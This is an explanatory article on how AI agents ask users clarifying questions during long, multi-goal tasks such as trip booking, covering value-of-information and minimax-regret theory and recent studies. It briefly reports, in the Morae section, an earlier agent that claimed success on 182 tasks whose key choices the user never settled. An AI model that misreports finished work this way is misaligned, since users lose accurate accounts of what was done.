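# How AI agents ask users about their preferences during long tasks with several goals

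## Why one question at the start is often not enough

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as clicking buttons, running code, searching databases or making bookings. A task can take hundreds of actions, but people often describe it in only a sentence or two, which leaves things out. The agent can fill a gap by guessing, looking up the answer, or asking the user a clarifying question, which is a question whose answer it needs for the task. Clarifying questions are one form of preference elicitation, which means finding out what a person wants by any method, including asking, offering choices or observing.

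Suppose a consultant writes to an agent: "Book my trip to Chicago for Tuesday's client meeting. Keep it cheap, get me there early and find a quiet hotel." This is a multi-objective request, meaning that it has several goals that may conflict, so the best result depends on how the user weighs them. The agent asks which airport the consultant will leave from, gets an answer and starts work. It compares fares, buys a ticket and opens a hotel site. The whole sequence of actions, from the first search to the last confirmation, is the agent's trajectory. Halfway through it, the consultant writes again to say that the client has moved the meeting to Thursday. This message is a new turn, which is one message from the user or the agent together with any actions the agent takes before replying. The agent's question at the start was sensible, but the ticket is now for the wrong day, and the hotel prices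 the agent has collected may be wrong too.

### Gaps, conflicts and changes of mind

Some of the trouble arises because the consultant left out information, such as a budget, or whether "early" means eight in the morning or the night before. A better opening message could have covered both if the agent had noticed the gaps, but agents often do not. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined agents that research a topic and write up an answer, and sorted their responses to incomplete requests into three groups: asking, stating an assumption, and carrying on without recognising the gap. The last was the most common response for every agent tested.

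An agent that notices it lacks information may still misjudge how much it lacks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with k, the smallest number of unknown facts that together settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. In the paper's example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers), so k is 3, even though a "yes" on gills is enough to identify the shark. The models tested, including GPT-5, tended to underestimate k. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated it about four times as often as they overestimated it, and they often stopped asking before they had enough information to answer. The tests used puzzles with fixed answers, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but no model can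 rely on a single question about a single fact to settle the answer when k is above 1.

Conflicting goals are harder to deal with at the start. The cheapest flight might land at two in the afternoon, while the one that lands at eight costs $200 more. The consultant may not know whether six hours are worth $200 until the choice is on the screen, and the agent cannot describe the choice until it has searched. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, found much the same in interviews with eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. A booked flight or hotel fixes a time and a place, which narrows every later decision. The professionals used intake forms, which are close to a single round of questions at the start, but clients often left them incomplete or ignored them. One professional said that "people didn't really like filling out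 forms". Travellers also struggled to put their wishes into words. One had a sense of the hotels she liked but did not know how to describe them to a system, so she preferred to browse until she recognised one. The professionals made up for this by asking follow-up questions in conversation. If a client mentioned hiking, for example, they would ask about paved paths or mountain trails.

In the same study, the travellers tried two AI planning tools, which tended to produce an itinerary too soon. The findings about the tools are dated because the sessions took place in 2024. The sessions were also short, at about half an hour per tool, and the sample was small. The study is still useful evidence of how people plan, and it suggests that a longer questionnaire at the start would not solve the problem.

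Preferences can also change or form during the task. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of agents that shop and book travel for simulated customers, opens with a user who wants a flight to New York. This user has forgotten to give dates, would accept a layover but not a higher price, and has a budget that no available flight meets. The user also does not realise that checked luggage matters until the agent shows a fare that includes it. No opening question could have drawn out the luggage preference, because it did not exist yet. The consultant's wish for Tuesday, by contrast, was real and correctly stated at the start, but it became a stale preference, one the user has since changed or withdrawn, so an agent that keeps following the original instruction will produce the wrong trip.

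*AcCoRD* also describes the agent's situation formally. The user has a goal g ("buy running shoes") and a set of preferences P ("under $80", "white"). At each step, the agent receives a new observation and uses it, along with its past observations and actions, to pick one action. That action either changes the environment or sends the user a message. The agent can therefore ask a question at any step, but only by using a step it could have used to work on the task.

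An agent that needs to ask more than one question should still avoid asking constantly or late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar ones. A question at step two would have prevented the wasted work. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) lists three drawbacks of questions: they interrupt the user, they hold up the work, and too many of them reduce trust in the agent. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) generally counts clarifying questions as support for a person's control over the outcome, but acknowledges that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer the most useful immediate answer.

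### Several readings, or not enough information

A request can be unclear in two ways that call for different questions. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which leads to a complete result. For example, "a quiet hotel" might mean one on a side street or one with thick walls. The agent could book either, so it would naturally list the alternatives and ask the user to choose. An underspecified request leaves out information the agent needs. If the user asks for a flight without giving a departure city, the agent can't tell which flight to buy and has to ask for the city.

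Both missing details and ambiguous commands turn up in ordinary use. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a web agent that pauses when a choice belongs to the user. Its design is based on a week of recorded commands from four blind or low-vision people using an earlier agent. In 182 tasks, that earlier agent reported success although the user had never settled something that mattered. In 107 of them, the command lacked details, such as travel dates. In the other 75, several options fitted the command equally well, as when three sparkling waters shared the lowest price. The 107 include a request for the "best chocolate" with no definition of "best", which could as easily count as ambiguous. The tasks that the agent reported as complete took 4.5 steps on average, and the point for a pause came at about step three, once the agent had something to show.

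An ambiguous request may be more dangerous than one with missing information when a user is available to answer, because the agent sees less reason to ask. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 tasks both ways. For example, a request to count the lines in a file was changed either to ask for a suitable summary (ambiguous) or to name the file without saying what to produce (missing). Missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. But agents that asked for help got no reply, which penalises the gaps that agents are most likely to notice. When the researchers estimated what would have happened if every question had brought full information, ambiguous goals lowered success more than missing ones. Pu and colleagues also found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents into confident mistakes,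 while deleting the information entirely could leave a gap visible enough to prompt a question.

### Four kinds of missing information

In later experiments, researchers sorted missing information by the part of the task it belongs to. Pu and colleagues derived four kinds from how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks.

| Kind | What the agent does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary": for whom, and how long? |
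| Constraint | The rules, limits or thresholds that apply | "Book a reasonable flight": within what budget? |
| Input | Which data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset": which one, and where is it? |
| Context | Background knowledge needed to read the request correctly | "Send the report to the team": which team? |

Kinds of missing information differ in how much the agent can find out without asking. It may find the right dataset by looking through folders, but the consultant's private spending limit isn't in any of them. The kinds also differ in how long an answer stays useful. Gulati and colleagues found that information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, while information about inputs kept some of its value until about halfway through.

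How much the user cares about one goal relative to another is central to multi-objective requests, but it fits the scheme badly. The nearest kind is constraint. However, a $400 limit only determines which flights are acceptable, so the agent still doesn't know whether to choose the $190 flight that lands at two or the $390 flight that lands at eight.

### Why most experiments use simulated users

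In most experiments on how agents ask questions, the agent questions a simulated user, a language model that is given the hidden goals. Pu and colleagues give theirs the original, complete request and the pieces they cut from it. It answers questions about those pieces and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a test built on travel tasks, the simulated traveller has a private profile with entries such as preferred cuisine and hotel type, and reveals nothing from it unless the agent asks.

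Researchers test agents with simulated users for practical reasons. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that recruiting real people for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Sessions can also be long. In the real sessions they collected, where people worked with agents on things like web apps and games, users sent a median of 7 messages per session in the set of shorter sessions and 26 in the set of longer projects. A simulated user can be run through thousands of such sessions, and researchers can check the results against the preferences they wrote for it beforehand.

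Simulated users don't behave quite like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give complete information up front, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Results also depend on which simulator is used. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the user, and the agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user.

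Simulated users can make repeated questions seem either less or more necessary than they are. A simulated user who volunteers everything in the first message leaves the agent little reason to ask later. The need to ask is exaggerated when the simulated user only answers questions, since a real consultant would probably mention that a meeting date had changed. These experiments are therefore better for comparing agents under equal conditions than for estimating how many questions a real person would need or tolerate.

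### From LookOut to Morae

The problem is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), a paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Several apply directly to clarifying questions: the software should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals, use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter while considering the disruption of bothering the user needlessly, and limit the harm from poor guesses.

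Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, a program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut waited, asked, or drafted the appointment without asking. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week, since the aim was to do less but get it right rather than make a precise mistake.

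The calculation behind the choice between acting and waiting is short. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. Let the benefit b be how much better it is to act than to wait if the user does have the goal, and let the harm h be how much worse it is to act than to wait if the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when p·b is greater than (1 − p)·h, that is, when p exceeds the threshold

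p* = h / (h + b)

This example uses invented values on Horvitz's scale, where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. Opening a calendar does a small harm of 0.2 if the user didn't want it and brings a benefit of 0.6 if they did. The program should then act when the probability that the user wants the calendar is above 0.25, so fairly weak evidence is enough. If the action is instead buying a non-refundable ticket, and the harm rises to 1 while the benefit stays the same, the threshold rises to about 0.63.

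LookOut made this choice one email at a time, with one kind of goal to detect and a small job to do. An agent planning a trip with three goals has to make it again at every booking, with different stakes each time. In 2025, Peng and colleagues reported that their data held few cases of repeated elicitation. In most of their tasks, the agent could finish once it had resolved a single ambiguity. They took this as a sign that the users' aims were simple, and expected that requests with several objectives would produce several unclear decision points, each of which might need its own exchange with the user. The commands in their data averaged about ten words, too short to test that expectation. Most of the other tests then available could not test it either. *AcCoRD* compares six earlier tests, all of which include preferences that the user holds back at the start, but none of which includes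 a preference that forms during the conversation.

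## Theory: what a question is worth, and when

LookOut's threshold determines whether the agent acts on a guess or waits. An agent that can also ask needs to know how much asking first is likely to improve the result. This improvement is called the value of information, and the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the theory of it in 1966. It equals the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected value of the best decision without it.

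### A worked example

Suppose the agent booking the consultant's trip has narrowed the options to two plans. Plan A is cheaper and lands in the afternoon, while plan B lands at eight. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that the consultant cares most about cost and a 0.4 probability that arrival time matters most. The values below are invented points on a single scale.

| Plan | If cost matters most (0.6) | If arrival time matters most (0.4) | Expected value |
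|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 60 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book plan A, which has an expected value of 68. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can book whichever plan fits, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The question is therefore worth up to 28 points. If the time and annoyance of answering would outweigh that gain for the consultant, the agent should book plan A without asking.

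All of the gain comes from the answer that changes the plan. If the consultant says "cost", the agent books plan A, as it would have anyway. If the consultant says "arrival time", the agent switches and gains 70 points, so the expected gain from asking is 0.4 × 70 = 28 points. A question is worth nothing for this decision if every possible answer leads to the same booking, however much the answers reveal about the consultant. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark on this principle. Its tasks are planning problems in which only a person knows some of the facts, and a solver computes exactly how much each missing fact can change the best decision. The benchmark also has controls for facts that don't change the plan.

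### Answers that come too late

In one of Howard's examples, a company bidding for a contract could raise its expected profit by 1/96 of a unit if it knew its own costs perfectly. Grum (1977), in *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a Stanford thesis that Howard supervised, pointed out that the information is worth this much only if it is both "timely" and "fresh". It is worth nothing if it arrives after the company bids, and it may be out of date if it arrives long before.

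In the travel example, asking late lowers the question's value. Suppose the agent asks only after it has started booking plan A, when switching to plan B would lose 50 points to fees and wasted work. For a consultant who cares about arrival time, plan B is then worth 40 points rather than 90, only 20 more than plan A. The same question is now worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. If switching would lose 70 points or more, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would keep plan A whatever the answer.

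Gulati and colleagues extend this idea to tasks with many actions. In their model, an agent lacks one kind of information, d (the goal, a constraint, an input or some context), and receives it at time t. The commitment C_d(t) is the share of actions already taken that depend on d. The value of the clarification then has an upper limit:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

VOI_d(0) is what the information would have been worth at the start. If that was 28 points and the agent has since committed half of its actions, the information is now worth at most 14. Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to grow quickly for goals, because an early choice of approach shapes everything after it. They expected it to grow more evenly for inputs, since only some steps use the data.

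The model assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions, which is true of a non-refundable ticket but not of most hotel bookings or edits to code. It also counts every action equally. In the travel example, a single purchase could cut the value of the question from 28 to 8, but if that purchase is one action out of 30, the formula only lowers the limit to about 27. The limit is still correct, but too loose to be much use. The model also treats the missing information as fixed for the whole task, so it doesn't cover a consultant who changes their mind.

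The paper's definition of commitment, the share of actions taken so far that depended on the goal, also has a problem. Taken literally, it makes an agent fully committed after one step if that step depended on the goal, so a clarification at step two would be worthless. The formula makes more sense if commitment is a share of all the actions the task requires.

Even on that reading, the formula fits the measured timing curves unevenly. On one set of code-repair tasks, agents that received the missing goal 70% of the way through solved 81% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 83% when they had the full request from the start and 46% when they got no clarification. If the formula held, only about 5% of the work could have been committed by the 70% point. The sample was small, but the result suggests that agents can sometimes repair a lot of work done on a wrong assumption.

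### Answers that go out of date

The case for asking again rests on freshness. Suppose the consultant answered "cost" at the start, and at each stage of the task there is a probability of 0.1 that the priority flips, from cost to arrival time or back again. After n stages, the probability that cost still matters most is

p_n = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

After five stages this is about 0.66, so the agent should be 66% sure of an answer it was once certain of. Plan A is still the better guess, but there is now a 34% chance that the consultant would prefer plan B. Discovering this would gain 70 points, so asking again is worth about 23.5 points, nearly as much as the original question was.

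Switching later also loses more points. The last column of the table below assumes that this loss grows by 10 points per stage, reaching 50 at the fifth.

| Stages since the answer | Probability that cost still matters most | Value of asking again if switching is free | Value if switching costs 10 more at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 17.1 | 9.8 |
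| 4 | 0.70 | 20.7 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 23.5 | 6.7 |

With both effects included, the best time to ask again is after three stages. Before then, the consultant probably hasn't changed their mind, and afterwards the agent can do less about a change. If an interruption subtracts 8 points, asking again is worthwhile after two, three or four stages but not after one or five. In real tasks, the cost of switching rarely rises this smoothly. If one step is a non-refundable purchase, the cost jumps at that step, and the best time to check is just before it.

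Grum worked out how quickly information loses its value in a model of this kind. In the thesis's main example, a hidden state moves between two values, and a decision maker guesses it in every period, winning 100 points for a correct guess and losing 100 for a wrong one. Learning the state once, at the start, is worth about 172 points to someone who needs one period to react, and nothing to someone who needs more than eight. Grum proved that the remaining value falls each period to at most a fixed fraction of what it was. This fraction measures how quickly the starting state stops mattering, and it is 0.7 in the example. For the consultant's priorities, the corresponding number is the 0.8 in the formula above.

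The proof assumes that the decision maker learns nothing else along the way. An agent often does learn more, since a user may mention a change without being asked, and each such message reduces the need to check. Grum also noted that someone who knows exactly when they will decide can choose when to collect information accordingly. When the timing is uncertain, refreshing the information at regular intervals can be the best policy under certain conditions. An agent usually knows when it is about to buy something, so it has less reason than Grum's decision maker to ask on a fixed schedule.

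### Questions that are useful only together

An agent with several possible questions can go wrong by judging each one separately. Suppose it has found a flexible fare worth 60 points to any consultant, and a cheap package worth 100 to a consultant who would accept both a layover and a distant hotel, but 0 to anyone else. The consultant accepts each with probability 0.5, independently of the other. If the agent asks only about the layover and the answer is "yes", the expected value of the package rises to 50, which is still below 60. The agent would choose the flexible fare whatever the answer, so the question is worth nothing. The same is true of asking only about the hotel. If the agent asks both questions, there is a one in four chance that both answers are "yes", in which case it gains 40 points by choosing the package. Asking both is therefore worth 10 points.

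Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, dealt with this by treating preference elicitation as a sequence of decisions. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model of someone who acts step by step without being able to see the whole state of the world. Here, the hidden part is the user's utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. At every step the system either asks a question, at a cost, or makes a final decision. An answer may be wrong with a known probability, and the system uses it to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Leaving aside a discount on later rewards, the value of holding beliefs b is

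V(b) = the larger of (the best expected utility from deciding now) and (the best value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + Σ P(r | q, b) × V(b_r))

where c(q) is the cost of the question, r is a possible answer and b_r is what the system would believe after hearing it. V appears on both sides, so the value of a question includes the value of whatever the system might ask next. A one-question calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that the system will decide straight after the answer.

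Boutilier used an example with seven outcomes to show the difference between considering one question and asking several. The user values two neighbouring outcomes out of six at 0.9 to 1 each, and the other four at almost nothing. The system doesn't know which pair the user prefers. It can choose a gamble with equal chances of two neighbouring outcomes, or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. One "yes" leaves two possible pairs, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.73 on average, slightly less than the safe outcome. The one-question method therefore assigns no value to any question and takes the safe outcome. Boutilier's method asks several questions, with a penalty of 0.02 each, to find the right pair, and the matching gamble is worth about 0.95.

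Planning ahead like this is hard to compute. Boutilier had to approximate the values, and on some runs the errors led the system to ask several more questions after it already had enough information to decide. The model also assumes that the user's utility function never changes, so repeating a question is useful only because the earlier answer may have been wrong. Boutilier named utilities that change over time as a challenge for later work.

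A question can also seem not worth asking if its value is calculated for the current task alone. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which asking about a seat preference subtracts 0.15 from the user's benefit and knowing it adds 0.05 to each flight booking. The question isn't worth asking for one booking, but it is for four, which together gain 0.20. In the paper's simulated test, about a third of the missing preferences worth asking about over 20 tasks were worth it only because of later tasks. A method that valued questions by the current task alone acquired 5% of these preferences, while one that estimated future use acquired 80%. Asking about everything left users worse off than asking nothing. The calculation covers separate tasks, but it should also apply to one long task in which the same preference matters repeatedly. If the consultant's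 trip involves six bookings, and each is a choice between money and time, one answer about that trade-off can improve all six.

### How language models estimate the value

The theory needs a list of things the user might want, with probabilities and values attached. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets the probabilities from a language model. The model first estimates how likely each possible intention is. For each candidate question, it then predicts the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each one. The method calculates how much the answers would raise the value of the best action on average, then subtracts a fixed penalty, c, for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

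The researchers tested the method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In the guessing games, naming the right animal was worth 1 point and naming the right disease was worth 10, so the method asked more questions about diseases. The main baseline was an agent that kept asking until its confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had to tune for each task and each penalty for asking a question. The new method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned baseline in 18 of 20 conditions.

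The new method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the guessing games with Gemini, it beat the best rival by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question, but lost by 0.90 when it was 0.10. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The method asks only when it expects a net gain, so with accurate probabilities it should not, on average, score below an agent that never asks. It most likely overestimated what some answers were worth. It also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. It chose from questions written in advance, so the results don't show how well an agent would write its own.

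*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) instead uses expected information gain, which is how much a question is likely to reduce uncertainty about the right solution. A model writes a sample of possible solutions and a few candidate questions, then works out the answer each solution implies for each question. If all solutions are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits them in half. In an animal-guessing game, choosing questions this way worked better than letting the model pick one directly, although the advantage was smaller for the more capable of the two main models tested.

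Information gain is simpler to calculate because it doesn't require values for outcomes, but without those values an agent can't use it to decide when to stop asking. In the travel example, the question about cost or arrival time resolves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question. That figure stays the same after the agent has started booking plan A, when the question's value has fallen from 28 to 8, and after switching plans has become too expensive to be worthwhile. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between how much information an agent acquires and how useful that information is for a decision. The difference also matters when researchers use information gain as a reward in training.

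### Where the numbers come from

All of these methods need somebody to supply probabilities, and an overconfident agent will ask too few questions. If the agent in the travel example puts the probability of "cost" at 0.95 when 0.6 would be right, it will value the question at 3.5 points instead of 28 and judge that even a modest interruption outweighs the benefit of asking.

There is evidence that models' own probabilities are unreliable. Dong and colleagues found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Kobalczyk and colleagues got clearly worse results when they used the model's probabilities to choose questions than when they treated every candidate as equally likely. Their models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Equal probabilities are reasonable for choosing between questions, but they are a poor basis for deciding what to do without an answer. In the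 travel example, they would make plan B look better than plan A, and an agent that then acted without asking would lose 8 points on average.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent by how much value it loses compared with a reference planner, counting wrong answers, conversation length and unhelpful questions. The benchmark treats all the listed meanings of a request as equally likely, so an agent that assumes equal probabilities is right by design. That assumption would not hold for real users, who tend to mean some things more often than others.

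A question is worth less when the answer may be wrong. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume that users always answer truthfully, though they acknowledge that people make mistakes or say "I don't know". If the consultant's answer is wrong one time in five, the question in the travel example is worth about 15 points rather than 28.

The penalty for interrupting the user is the least well-founded number of all. It has to be on the same scale as the value of the result, so someone must decide how many points of trip quality a minute of the consultant's attention is worth. Boutilier used 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 in different examples. Ta and colleagues apply a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) that the agent writes but none for the user's reply, so a short question that requires a long answer gets only a small penalty. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, which they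 call a simplification, and studies of interruption show that the effect depends on when the interruption comes. In their own results, the best of the simpler strategies was to keep asking until 90% confident when the penalty was 0.01, and never to ask when it was 0.20.

A rough estimate of the penalty for interrupting the user is sometimes enough. In the travel example, the first question is worth asking at a penalty of either 2 or 20 points. Asking again one stage later is worth only 6 or 7 points, so it is justified if the penalty is 5 points but not if it is 10.

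## Theory: conflicting objectives and preferences not yet formed

So far, the consultant has cared mainly about cost or mainly about arrival time. Most travellers care about both, and an agent has to find out roughly how much each matters to them. Suppose it has found three flights and scored each from 0 to 1 on price and speed, where higher is better.

| Flight | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
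| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 |

All three are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A fourth flight that scored 0.5 on both goals would not be, because Y beats it on both. The agent can discard that flight without asking, since nobody who cares only about price and speed would want it. The agent has to know something about the user to choose between X, Y and Z.

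### Weights, and how to avoid asking for them

Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Decisions with multiple objectives*, a book first published in 1976, set out how to combine conflicting goals into a single measure of value. The simplest version is a weighted sum. If w is the weight on price, the value of a flight is

U = w × price + (1 − w) × speed

This gives 0.2 + 0.7w for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.9 − 0.7w for Z. X is therefore best when w is above 0.571, Z is best when it is below 0.429, and Y is best in between.

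The agent could ask the consultant for w, but few people could give a useful answer. Emmerich and Deutz note in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) that people often find it easier to rank two solutions they can see than to put weights on their goals. A weight also depends on the range of outcomes being compared. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, define it as the difference in value between the best and worst levels of one goal, with the others held fixed. If fares run from $190 to $390, the weight on price reflects how much a $200 saving matters. If all the fares are within $10 of one another, the weight should be close to zero, even if the consultant is very careful with money. An answer like "price is 70% of it" is no use unless the agent knows what range of fares the consultant had in mind.

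The agent can instead find the best flight with at most two questions, without learning the exact weight. It first asks "X or Y?" If the consultant picks X, w must be above 0.571, so X is the best of the three and the agent can book it. If the consultant picks Y, the agent asks "Y or Z?" and books the one the consultant picks.

Comparisons get harder as the options differ in more ways. Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people have difficulty considering more than five or six attributes at once, so most of their questions vary a few attributes and hold the rest constant. An agent could show the consultant two trips that include the same hotel and differ only in fare and arrival time.

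Holding the hotel constant is safe only if it doesn't affect how the consultant trades money against time. It might, since landing at eight is worth more if the hotel room is ready at nine than if it is ready at three. A plain weighted sum can't represent this dependence. Braziunas and Boutilier use a more general model that groups goals that affect one another and values each group as a whole, but it requires more complicated questions.

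### Minimax regret

An agent also needs to know when it has asked enough. If it has probabilities for what the user might want, it can use the value of information to decide. If it doesn't, it can use minimax regret, which measures how much the agent could lose by choosing now, in the worst case that fits the user's answers so far.

Let 𝒰 be the set of utility functions that are still possible. Braziunas and Boutilier define the measure in three steps:

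- The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) for any u in 𝒰.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any option has, and the agent chooses that option.

Before the agent asks anything, w could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the agent books X and the consultant cares only about speed, Z would have been better by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Booking Z has the same maximum regret, because the consultant may care only about price. Y is never worse than the best flight by more than 0.3, so an agent that can't ask should book Y.

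| What the consultant has chosen | Possible w | Maximum regret of X | Of Y | Of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| X over Y | 0.571 to 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Y over X | 0 to 0.571 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Y over X, and Y over Z | 0.429 to 0.571 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| X over Z | 0.5 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the third row, Z has the lowest maximum regret even though the consultant has just chosen Y over X. That choice shows that speed matters at least moderately, so Z can be worse than the best flight by at most 0.1, while Y might be worse by 0.3.

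The last row shows that the best first question depends on how good the result has to be. "X or Z?" can't always identify the best flight, because Y might be better than either, but the flight the consultant picks is at most 0.05 worse than the best one. One question is always enough if that is close enough, but if the agent must find the very best flight, "X or Y?" is the better first question, because the answer may identify that flight immediately.

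*RIGA* (2023) applies this rule to larger problems. The system asks questions one at a time until the minimax regret drops below a chosen tolerance. In *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues looked for questions that would reduce this regret quickly. Several of their methods needed few questions and ran fast enough for live use.

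The guarantee holds only if the user's answers are accurate. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which also narrows the possible preferences with a series of either-or choices, explicitly makes the usual assumption that the user has one true utility function and answers without mistakes. If the consultant taps X by accident, the calculated regret falls to zero and the agent stops asking. Minimax regret can also be too cautious. Even if nearly all travellers cared mostly about price, an agent following the rule would still book Y when it couldn't ask.

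### When no weight fits

If Y scores 0.5 on both goals instead of 0.6, it is still Pareto-optimal, because X is slower and Z is more expensive. But its weighted sum is now 0.5 at every weight, while X scores higher than that when w is above 0.429 and Z does when w is below 0.571, so at least one of them always beats Y. Emmerich and Deutz explain that weighted sums generally tend to favour extreme options when the Pareto-optimal options form a curve that bends inwards.

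A consultant could reasonably want Y, for example because either a very high fare or a very late arrival would cause trouble at work. Choosing Y over X implies a weight below 0.429, and choosing Y over Z implies a weight above 0.571. No weight satisfies both conditions. An agent that relies on weighted sums might mistake this error in its model for inconsistency in the consultant's preferences.

Emmerich and Deutz cover an alternative, the Chebyshev distance, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With equal weights and an ideal score of 1 on both goals, the largest shortfall is 0.8 for X and Z but only 0.5 for Y, so the method selects Y. With suitable weights, it can select any Pareto-optimal option. It can also produce a tie between a Pareto-optimal option and one that is worse on some goals and better on none, so in practice users of the method add a small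 term to break such ties.

### Limits, trade-offs and priorities

"Keep it cheap" could mean several things, including a hard constraint such as a $400 limit set by the consultant's employer. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses hard constraints to define the set of acceptable plans and the user's other preferences to rank them. Direct questions such as "What is the most you can spend?" or "Do you have to be there by nine?" suit constraints. Constraints can also lead the agent to options that it would miss using weights. If it requires a speed score of at least 0.5 and then takes the best price, it will choose Y even when Y scores only 0.5 on both speed and price.

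Users don't always treat their limits as final. In *AcCoRD*, one simulated traveller wants an upgrade to business class for under $150 but will settle for $200. The traveller mentions the second figure only after the agent has explained that the first is impossible. So when nothing meets a constraint, the agent has to say so and show what is available, since asking for the limit again would bring the same answer.

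"Keep it cheap" more often expresses a trade-off, in which enough of one goal can make up for less of another. Here, offering a choice between real options works better than asking directly, because "How much is an earlier arrival worth to you?" is another way of requesting a weight. "This flight is $200 more and lands six hours earlier. Which would you prefer?" gives the consultant two specific flights to compare.

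The third possibility is a strict priority, where the second goal matters only if options tie on the first. The agent can ask for a ranking, but it shouldn't assume that the answer is a strict priority. Under a strict priority on price, the agent would choose X, which scores 0.9 on price and 0.2 on the second goal, over a flight that scores 0.89 and 0.9. Few people who rank price first mean that. The agent can distinguish a strict priority from a large weight by asking a follow-up such as "Would you pay $10 more to land six hours earlier?"

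### Preferences that people form while choosing

All of these methods assume that the person being questioned already has preferences to reveal. A catalogue description of Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* has a confused decision maker "systematically probe his true feelings". In the preface, Keeney and Raiffa write that their approach is for people who want to think hard and systematically about important problems. Someone who has asked an agent to book a flight probably doesn't want to think about the booking that way.

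Psychologists have also questioned whether people have preferences before they are asked about them. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. If their preferences had been fixed, they would have ranked the gambles the same way both times. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998), argued more broadly that people often construct their preferences as they choose, and that these preferences depend on how the question is asked and which options are offered.

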